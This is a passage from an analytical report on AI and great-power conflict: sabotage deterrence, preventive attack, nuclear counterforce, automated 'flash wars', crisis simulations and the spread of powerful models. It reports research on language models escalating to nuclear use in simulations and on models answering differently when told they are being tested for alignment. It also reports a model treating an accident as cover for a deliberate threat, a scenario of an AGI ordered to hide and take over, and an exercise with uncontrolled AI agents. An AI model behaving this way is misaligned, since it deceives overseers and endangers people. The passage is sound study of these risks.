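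That reply assumes the victim knows who attacked and why. The mildest forms of sabotage are also the easiest to deny. If a training run fails and nobody can tell whether China or a software bug was responsible, the failure can't serve as a warning. China could claim responsibility, but then American leaders would face pressure to retaliate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller raises the same problem for the defender, who will find it hard to deter a state with threats of retaliation if that state expects not to be caught.

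Sabotage might also fail to stop the leader. American companies could move training into hardened underground sites or spread it over many places. The counterargument is that computing power is now concentrated in a few large sites, and moving it would cost money and take time, during which China could catch up. China might also claim to have hidden malicious code in American models. Even if the claim were false, it could make the Pentagon afraid to use them.

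MAIM also depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Delaney points out that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places, so that attacks kill fewer people, and should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can spy on them and break in. The United States and the Soviet Union deliberately left themselves exposed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their missile defences to avoid weakening deterrence. But the treaty bound both sides, and both already had nuclear weapons. A company seems much less likely to leave its most valuable product open to Chinese hackers to help keep the peace.

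*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that great powers should rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, not enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It disagrees with MAIM partly about what to fear. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept a considerable risk of war to delay it.

If humans could control AI, that reason for accepting the risk would disappear, removing one motive for sabotage. Some of the reasons for both sides to slow down together would disappear too. In Delaney's account, a China frightened enough of superintelligence to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to agree to a joint slowdown. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses the race as a series of games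 and finds that dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Controllable AI would remove the danger of misalignment, making a bargain between the rivals harder to reach.

### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of variables for assessing when a state would attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios.

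Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four key variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict includes extortion by a stronger rival as well as war. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages to whoever gets it first, and expect those advantages to last.

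Most of this matches the theory of commitment problems, in which a declining state fights if it expects to lose more from the coming shift in power than from war. But that theory's simplest examples assume that war settles the dispute. If a rival could rebuild a bombed data centre in a year, the attacker would suffer all the damage of starting a war, gain only a short delay, and might then have to attack again.

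The study found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that states seem more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is surprising because in the usual story, including the one about A and B, the weaker side attacks in desperation.

The four variables suggest an explanation. A state that is behind would have to attack a rival that has better technology, and do so based on a forecast, since nobody yet knows what AGI will do. It could also try to copy the leader instead. A state that has AGI has seen what the technology can do, so it knows what it would lose if its rival had it too. It may also have better weapons, perhaps including cyberattacks that take few resources, and may have less to fear from retaliation.

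An attack of this kind fits the coordination argument less well. If a monopolist cripples its rival's laboratories with almost no harm to itself, the outcome is domination. It becomes a coordination failure if the victim retaliates, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and both end up worse off than they would have been under a deal to share or limit the technology.

Some evidence suggests that the weaker side might attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a strategy game in which people play governments and companies in an AI race. Governments that saw themselves as falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers said their concern about this had grown over the years. Players don't face the real consequences of war, but the results show that military action occurs to people who think through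 the race, even though many governments have never had to consider it.

Real governments have made desperate attacks too. Mueller's example is Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because it thought the alternative was worse. China's leaders might think the same if they were about to lose the AI race decisively. But Mueller also describes a China that doesn't want to attack, because it lets the Americans pay for the breakthroughs, steals or imitates them, and relies on being better at putting the technology to use. Sabotaging American laboratories would damage its own source of ideas.

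RAND's main advice is to make attacks less rewarding. Its study of preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no small number of sites is essential. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, turn this into a general strategy, inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

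This is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. An AI industry that could survive an attack would be a less tempting target, but a rival could no longer restrain it by threatening sabotage. Governments can't fully pursue both policies, and a half-finished Rideout might be worse than either. If China expected American data centres to be beyond its reach in two years, and still feared what they would produce, it would have a reason to attack before then. Mueller also notes that defenders must pay for most protection in advance, and that an AI industry has so many weak points that protecting some of them may achieve little.

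### Whether a lead in AI could defeat nuclear weapons

The fear behind these attacks is that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all its rivals, and keep doing so, despite their nuclear weapons. The leader would need to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, or to stop nearly everything the rival launched. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

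To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to find every submarine at sea, road-mobile missile launcher, bomber and hidden weapons store, and destroy them all at about the same time. AI could help most with finding them, by combining sonar, satellite images, radio signals and other data and searching it all much faster than human analysts can. But the sensors would still have to be in the right places, and thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work during the attack.

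Suppose the rival has 100 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or only 37%. Even if the chance for each launcher were 99.9%, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one survived, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

Nobody could rehearse such an attack either. A government can improve its air traffic control by watching how it performs every day, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to mislead the attacker. AI could run a huge number of simulations, but leaders would have no good way to tell whether the simulations were right. Fearon thinks no AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

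The defender would also respond. It could add decoys, keep bombers in the air, and move launchers at random. If a commander chooses a route by tossing a coin in a closed room, even a superintelligence can't predict the result, because it doesn't have the information. Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

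Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles that change course unpredictably, accompanied by decoys, would soon overwhelm any system that had to track them all. A desperate state could also smuggle in small nuclear weapons, just as smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI could detect all of those weapons too.

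Cyberattack is a more serious problem for this argument. The calculation above assumes that launchers survive or fail independently, but one flaw in a shared command network could disable all of them together. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from other networks far more thoroughly than states do now. Any disruption to communications would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered. Fearon concedes that there would be no obvious defence if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, or their leaders, though several other problems might then be more urgent than nuclear weapons.

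If Fearon is right, economic growth wouldn't give the leader much power over a nuclear rival either. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population, but its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion. Fearon therefore thinks the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify panic or preventive attacks.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reaches a different conclusion because it looks at the contest over time. Every countermeasure takes time to build, and a state with much better AI could develop an answer to each one before the defender finished it. The paper estimates that a state could break out of nuclear deterrence two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The defender's options include treaties, alliances, larger arsenals and higher alert levels.

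Fearon has the better argument on whether a state could be confident in a disarming strike. The attacker must disable almost all of the defender's weapons, while the defender needs only a few to survive, and cheap decoys can multiply the attacker's work. But two to five years is too short to design and build a new class of missile submarine, and the countermeasures that a frightened state could adopt quickly tend to be the dangerous ones, such as higher alert, missiles that nobody can recall, or bombs hidden in a rival's cities. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous. Even if deterrence survives the arrival of AGI, the effort to preserve it might cause a nuclear war.

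### Why belief in an advantage could be enough

B bombed A's data centres because of a forecast, and would have done so even if the forecast had been wrong. Mueller argues that stability depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI than on what leaders believe about it. Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

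Such beliefs will be hard to check. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* compares AI with the first Soviet atomic test, which was carried out in secret. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples, so Washington soon had physical evidence, but some senior officials still didn't want to believe that the American monopoly had ended. A breakthrough in AI leaves no fallout to detect, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models shocked American observers even though they had been watching Chinese AI closely.

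Ignorance could also prevent a war. Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to bomb anyone to stop it. Clark therefore asks whether experts should explain the possible power of AI to political leaders. Doing so may help leaders prepare, but it may also make them more willing to attack. Clark calls this a trap and notes that the case for informing people is less conclusive than it first appears.

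Kreps and Brundage disagree about how fast AI should advance. Kreps thinks the dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states must guess about each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race could make war less likely. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, since competitors in a hurry cut corners and have less time to agree on rules. A faster race would shorten the period of guessing, but it would also make the expected shift in power more sudden, which is what drives a declining state to attack. States that believe they are racing for decisive weapons also have little reason to be transparent, so Kreps's proposal would work best for rivals that were already fairly open with each other.

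Fearon doubts that states that believed they had a better first strike would often plan a surprise attack, since few political goals would justify the risk. The greater danger is a crisis that begins as an ordinary dispute over something else, in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

### The American lead and Taiwan

A small lead in AI probably wouldn't frighten a rival into war. As Delaney points out, there is no threshold that would make a country supreme if it got there a week before its rival. The risk of war depends on how large the gap in capability is and whether it is growing.

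At the end of 2026 the strongest AI models come from American companies, and China's best openly released models are some months behind. China also has less computing power than the United States, and Delaney suggests that this could push its researchers towards new kinds of AI that need less.

A lead of some months is far shorter than the two to five years needed to overcome nuclear deterrence in even the more alarming analysis, so for now there is good reason to expect China to follow closely behind and not attack. The gap in computing power could matter more later, if AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI. A country with many more chips could then run many more automated researchers and pull away quickly. China might be unable to keep up even if it stole the American models, because it would have fewer chips to run them on.

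Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China because, as Delaney notes, Russia has little hope of competing in AI by other means. Its very large nuclear arsenal also makes it more able than most countries to make effective threats.

Taiwan is where the rivalry over AI is most likely to become entangled with an older dispute. China claims the island, and factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade could slow American AI without an attack on American soil. In the strategy game that Axios described, chip supply disruptions slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and they made the situation less stable.

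AI could also affect the fighting. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. American bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. The usual remedies of moving forces around, hiding them and spreading them out would work better if the United States had time to apply them before a crisis. On the whole, Fearon expects AI to favour the defender in conventional war, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory, exposing itself to more accurate fire. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would have even less cover.

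A war over Taiwan would remove much of the restraint that now protects data centres. Mueller expects that either country might attack the other's AI industry during such a war, to weaken it or put pressure on its leaders, even if AI had not caused the war. Delaney agrees that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. Neither side could safely rely on conventional strength to win. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side losing on the battlefield can always bid again by raising the risk of nuclear war, and the result depends on which side cares more about the stakes.

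## Crises in which military AI obeys but outruns its commanders

In the original story of A and B, one government chose to start a preventive war. Two states could also end up in a war that neither chose, because each had told its machines to react faster than people can think.

### How two sensible sets of orders can start a fight

Suppose A and B patrol the same stretch of sea with uncrewed aircraft, and each gives its system an order that makes sense on its own. A's commanders know that an enemy often jams a patrol just before attacking it, so they order their system to respond to jamming by sending more aircraft and switching on targeting radar. B's commanders know that an enemy switches on targeting radar just before firing, so they order their system to jam any such radar.

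A faulty transmitter on a fishing boat interferes with one of A's patrols. A's system classifies this as jamming, sends more aircraft and switches on their radars. B's system jams the radars, so A's system sends still more aircraft. If each round takes 20 seconds and the officers need ten minutes to understand what is happening, there will be 30 rounds before anyone makes a decision. By then each side's screens show a large force that is jamming its aircraft or aiming at them, and each side's standing orders may well allow it to fire.

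Nobody tested the two sets of orders together, because both states keep their orders secret.

The commanders had a reason to delegate. An officer who spends ten minutes checking each response is safe enough if the rival does the same, but if the rival responds in seconds, the officer may lose the aircraft before finishing the check. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that militaries would have to speed up to match faster competitors, even ones whose machines made bad decisions. A and B might both prefer to keep people checking, but neither can see whether the other's software waits for a person to check, and a programmer could remove the wait overnight.

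Control includes being able to stop a system, so a weapon that acts too fast for anyone to stop is not fully controllable, and a war it caused would partly be a failure of control. In the story, though, A's officers could have switched their system off any time after they understood what was happening. They would have been afraid to do it while B's was still running.

A clash between drones could become nuclear if it affected the systems that carry nuclear orders. Kimball (2026) warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the Pentagon plans to integrate conventional and nuclear command systems. A cyberattack meant to blind some drones could then look like an attempt to disable the nuclear arsenal. Kimball also worries about "automation bias", the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement.

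### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets had an accident of this kind on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' account at length in *The Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In a normal market, tying sales to volume would stop a large seller from swamping the buyers.

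Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much. They and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they soon began passing contracts to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures showing that, in 14 seconds at the worst of the crash, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. All of this counted as trading volume, so the selling algorithm's rule called for more sales. At 9% of volume, those 27,000 contracts alone would mean selling another 2,430.

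By 2:45 less than 1% of the morning's buying orders were left. The damage spread to individual shares and funds, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern of trading as prices fell, so they had not malfunctioned or panicked.

Futures prices stopped falling when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave people time to enter, change or cancel orders. By 3:08 futures prices were almost back to their earlier level.

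War has no exchange that can stop everybody at once, as an article in Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out when it warned of a "flash war". The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests building circuit breakers like those used in trading into military AI. But a five-second pause is safe for a trader because all the other traders have to pause too. If only one side's drones paused, the other side's could destroy them, so each side would need an agreement with the other and some way of checking that the other's circuit breaker was real. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades made at absurd prices, and the deaths may make both publics want to keep fighting.

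In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading is entirely electronic, but aircraft take time to arrive, and they run out of fuel and missiles. The comparison fits cyberattacks and missile defence much better than an invasion. Machines could probably start a crisis in minutes, but people would still have hours or days to stop most wars from growing, though they might spend those hours trying to find out who had started the crisis.

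### When nobody knows who attacked

RAND has tested how people might respond to an attack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Fifty people, 17 of them current or former American officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

The advisers learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening in other countries. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the advisers had to recommend a response.

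Their advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they believed an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming made them favour more aggressive responses.

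In the second half of the exercise, the organisers revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. That half is about loss of control, but the first half would have looked the same if a third state had launched the attack with obedient AI. An American mobilisation would then have threatened China, which had played no part in the attack, and China would have had to decide how to respond without knowing why the United States was mobilising.

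The participants also found steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A government could take these steps while it investigated. But the exercise can't show how likely a mistaken war is, because the American advisers had no Chinese team to negotiate with and a real government would have had more than two hours.

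### Language models as leaders in a crisis

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, language models took the leaders' roles and ran invented countries, with options ranging from negotiating trade deals to using nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that every model tended to escalate at first, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare.

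*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player that it was an accident.

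At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. After a nuclear threat or strike by one player, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their other features may explain some of the difference. Facing defeat after a deadline is also a different kind of pressure from having too little time to think.

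The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. This is close to the danger described here, in which a player accepts a risk and chance then leads to catastrophe. But Payne wrote the accident rule, so its effects don't show how often real accidents would happen.

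The models were also following their instructions. Every game had a winner, and some players' briefings included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. A real president would presumably tell an AI adviser that avoiding nuclear war mattered more than winning.

Models look much more cautious when they only answer questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

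Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study. Some of the gap comes from repetition, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn gives about a 28% chance over a game. The rest probably comes from having an opponent, a deadline and something to win.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that a second try might give the opposite advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though Jensen and colleagues note that some differences of this kind may reflect real differences in strategy.

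Models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a single sentence telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average from 21 to 7. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on the answers of 12.

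These experiments don't measure how often real governments would go to war. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) is more useful because it gives models the same briefings and options as people in simulations designed for human training, but such comparisons are still scarce. The experiments do show how much a model's advice can depend on a deadline, the wording of a question or chance, which matters if frightened officials ask for that advice.

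### What might keep people in charge

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision in November 2024, and the Trump administration said in May 2026 that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made their own statements. The association lists none from North Korea or Israel.

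These promises are easy to believe because leaders have selfish reasons to keep them. A president who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would give up the most important power of the office and still get the blame. But Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest one reason to delegate anyway: automated nuclear threats may be more believable because people have less control over them.

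Most of the promises cover only the final decision to launch, not the earlier steps that could lead to nuclear war. The American, British and French wording also covers actions "critical to informing" that decision, which could include warnings and advice, but the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and aren't discussing enforcement. The head of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, as Kimball reports. Most of these pledges would allow a president to spend a few minutes choosing from a list of responses written by AI, and none of them would have stopped the drones at sea. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that leaders should at least know which assessments come from AI and have the time and authority to disregard them.

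AI could also make crises calmer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. AI could give leaders more time, too. Suppose a leader has 15 minutes to respond to a warning of attack and analysts need ten to check it. If AI cuts the check to two minutes, the leader has 13 minutes to think instead of five. In RAND's exercise, a quick and reliable answer about who was responsible would have removed most of the advisers' difficulty.

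This reply is strong when nobody knows what happened, but weaker when one side knows and can't convince the other. A's engineers might trace the first alarm to the fishing boat within a minute, but an enemy that wanted time to prepare an attack would tell B the same story. In one of Payne's games, Claude escalated by accident and then reasoned that the accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A rival that suspected this kind of thinking would have good reason to ignore the next apology.

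## Powerful AI in many hands with no common authority

If only two actors held powerful AI, each would have only the other to fear. If obedient AI spread to twenty governments, then to hundreds of companies, and then to anyone who could rent enough computers, any one of them could start a war or make a terrible mistake. Seth Herd thinks a world like that would probably end in disaster even if every AI did exactly what its owner said.

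### Why the first attacker might win

In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, Herd argues in four steps:

1. AGI follows the orders of whoever runs it.
2. The first people to have it don't stop others from getting it.
3. More and more people hold AGI that can improve itself.
4. One of them orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever does this first probably wins.

The first holders of powerful AI would have an obvious motive to stop everyone else. They could attempt a "pivotal act", the field's term for a drastic step that prevents anyone else from building AGI. Herd doubts that an early AGI could carry one out cleanly if AI improves gradually. It would have to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their computers, then watch the whole world for new ones. The sabotage could fail, a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate, or the people in charge could lose their nerve.

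An attacker would begin a takeover in secret. Its robots would build factories that make more robots, underground or even far from Earth, and its AGI would use them to become smarter and develop weapons until one worked. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking even when certain the others will keep the peace, and most governments probably wouldn't prefer ruling a wrecked planet to living peacefully with abundant AI.

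Schelling's game of surprise attack fits better. With his payoffs, a calculating player attacks only if the chance of a rival attacking unprovoked is above 50%. A single rival would have to be very reckless to reach that threshold. But with 14 rivals, each with a 5% chance of attacking unprovoked, the chance that at least one does is 51%. This makes the strong assumption that one attack could defeat every rival at once.

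Herd later decided that the first holders would probably attempt a pivotal act after all, even a risky one, because the danger was so obvious. A few holders with similar values might also act together to stop the spread. Herd thinks a handful of governments could survive for a time, but even they would eventually need their machines to find ways to cooperate that no human has thought of.

Herd's post quotes Eli Tyre's more systematic version of the argument. Tyre thinks a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if the decisive weapons favour either the attacker or the side with the smarter AI, and if someone can build and use them cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely because an aggressor can search through all possible weapons for one that meets them. The argument therefore depends on cheap or hidden attacks, a large advantage for whoever moves first, and a growing number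 of actors with powerful AI.

### Why the least careful country sets the risk

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

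In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups inside their borders from doing illegal things. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (over 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade.

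Bostrom describes four ways this could happen:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A technology that makes missile submarines easy to track |
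| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | Very many actors each do slight damage, which adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people would have missed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The story of A and B is a case of a "safe first strike". Herd's world also begins as a safe first strike, but comes to resemble "easy nukes" as more actors acquire powerful AI.

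The "easy nukes" scenario doesn't fit the coordination argument well, because someone who wants to destroy a city and does so has got what they wanted. The coordination failure is between governments, which would all prefer every country to police such people but can't rely on each other to do it.

Suppose every government but one bans a model that can design a pandemic virus, and the remaining government lets a company publish it. People everywhere can then download the model, and a virus made in one country can reach all the others. Bostrom thinks one actor's extra caution would do basically nothing against this kind of danger. Even halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or a million to devastate civilisation. On a logarithmic scale, halving the number covers only about 5%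 of the range from one to a million.

The least careful country matters less if the damage stays small. In one of Bostrom's variations, five people would need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Since Bostrom's remedies include worldwide surveillance, a mistaken belief in the hypothesis could do great harm.

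### How good intentions fail when many can act

Having more holders of powerful AI would be dangerous even if none of them wanted to destroy anything. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risk is too great. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the risk and releases the particles, which cools the planet for everyone.

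All twenty want what is best for the world, but their estimates contain errors, and the most optimistic estimate decides what happens. If each of N holders independently has a probability p of wrongly judging that a harmful action is worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N:

| Number of holders | Chance that someone acts if p is 1% | Chance that someone acts if p is 0.1% |
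|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Making each holder ten times more careful roughly cancels out a tenfold increase in their number.

Herd's pivotal act is a good candidate for this kind of mistake. Each holder might sincerely consider whether disabling everyone else's AI would save the world, and a single holder who wrongly decides that it would is enough to start a war. The formula assumes that the holders err independently. If they all consulted similar AI models, each additional holder would add less risk, but one piece of bad advice could mislead several of them at once.

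Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the holders share their reasoning before acting. If they can't, each should require stronger evidence before acting when more of the others could act. These remedies suit people with a common goal, but a frightened government is unlikely to treat its enemy's caution as evidence that it should be cautious too.

The same problem makes agreements harder to reach. If a treaty needs all twenty holders to sign, and each independently has a 95% chance of signing, it has only a 36% chance of coming into force.

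*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without permission. This may well be the right approach to most inventions and publications, but that is little reassurance if one of the exceptions could kill a billion people.

### How quickly powerful AI is spreading

Open-weight models are the best evidence on whether the number of holders will grow. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

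*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI's tests of open models from 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

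The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar assessment. It found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from February in hacking ability and to one from the previous December in general ability. But it also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

It isn't clear that the gap is still closing, though the estimates below are all under a year. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. Across all kinds of tasks, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. A stricter method gave six months instead of four. The true lag may be larger, because leading companies don't always release their best models and open models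 tend to do worse on tests that aren't public. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

Dangerous people use closed models too. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, was planning attacks with mostly closed AI models. The developer of a closed model can at least ban such users if it notices them.

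One reply is that few people have the computers to make much use of a copied model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, but a company or a well-funded gang could rent the hardware. Cheaper hardware also soon becomes enough for the same level of ability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models released a year or less earlier.

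AI's need for computing power protects against some dangers more than others. A small group trying to make a lethal virus needs a certain level of skill, and it can wait until a cheap model has that skill. But to overpower a government, the group has to beat the government's own AI, which will have improved in the meantime. If a group with 1,000 chips and a state with a million both run the same model, the state can run a thousand times as many copies. The spread of open models therefore supports Bostrom's worry about easy mass destruction more than Herd's worry that almost any holder could take over the world.

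### Wars that don't begin between great powers

Most research on AI and war concerns great powers, but many of the new holders of powerful AI would be smaller states and armed groups. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examined whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war could be at least a tenth as important a source of catastrophic risk as great-power war. They considered three hypotheses: that more such conflicts would make great-power war more likely, that they would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they would do the same for the expected harm from losing control of AI.

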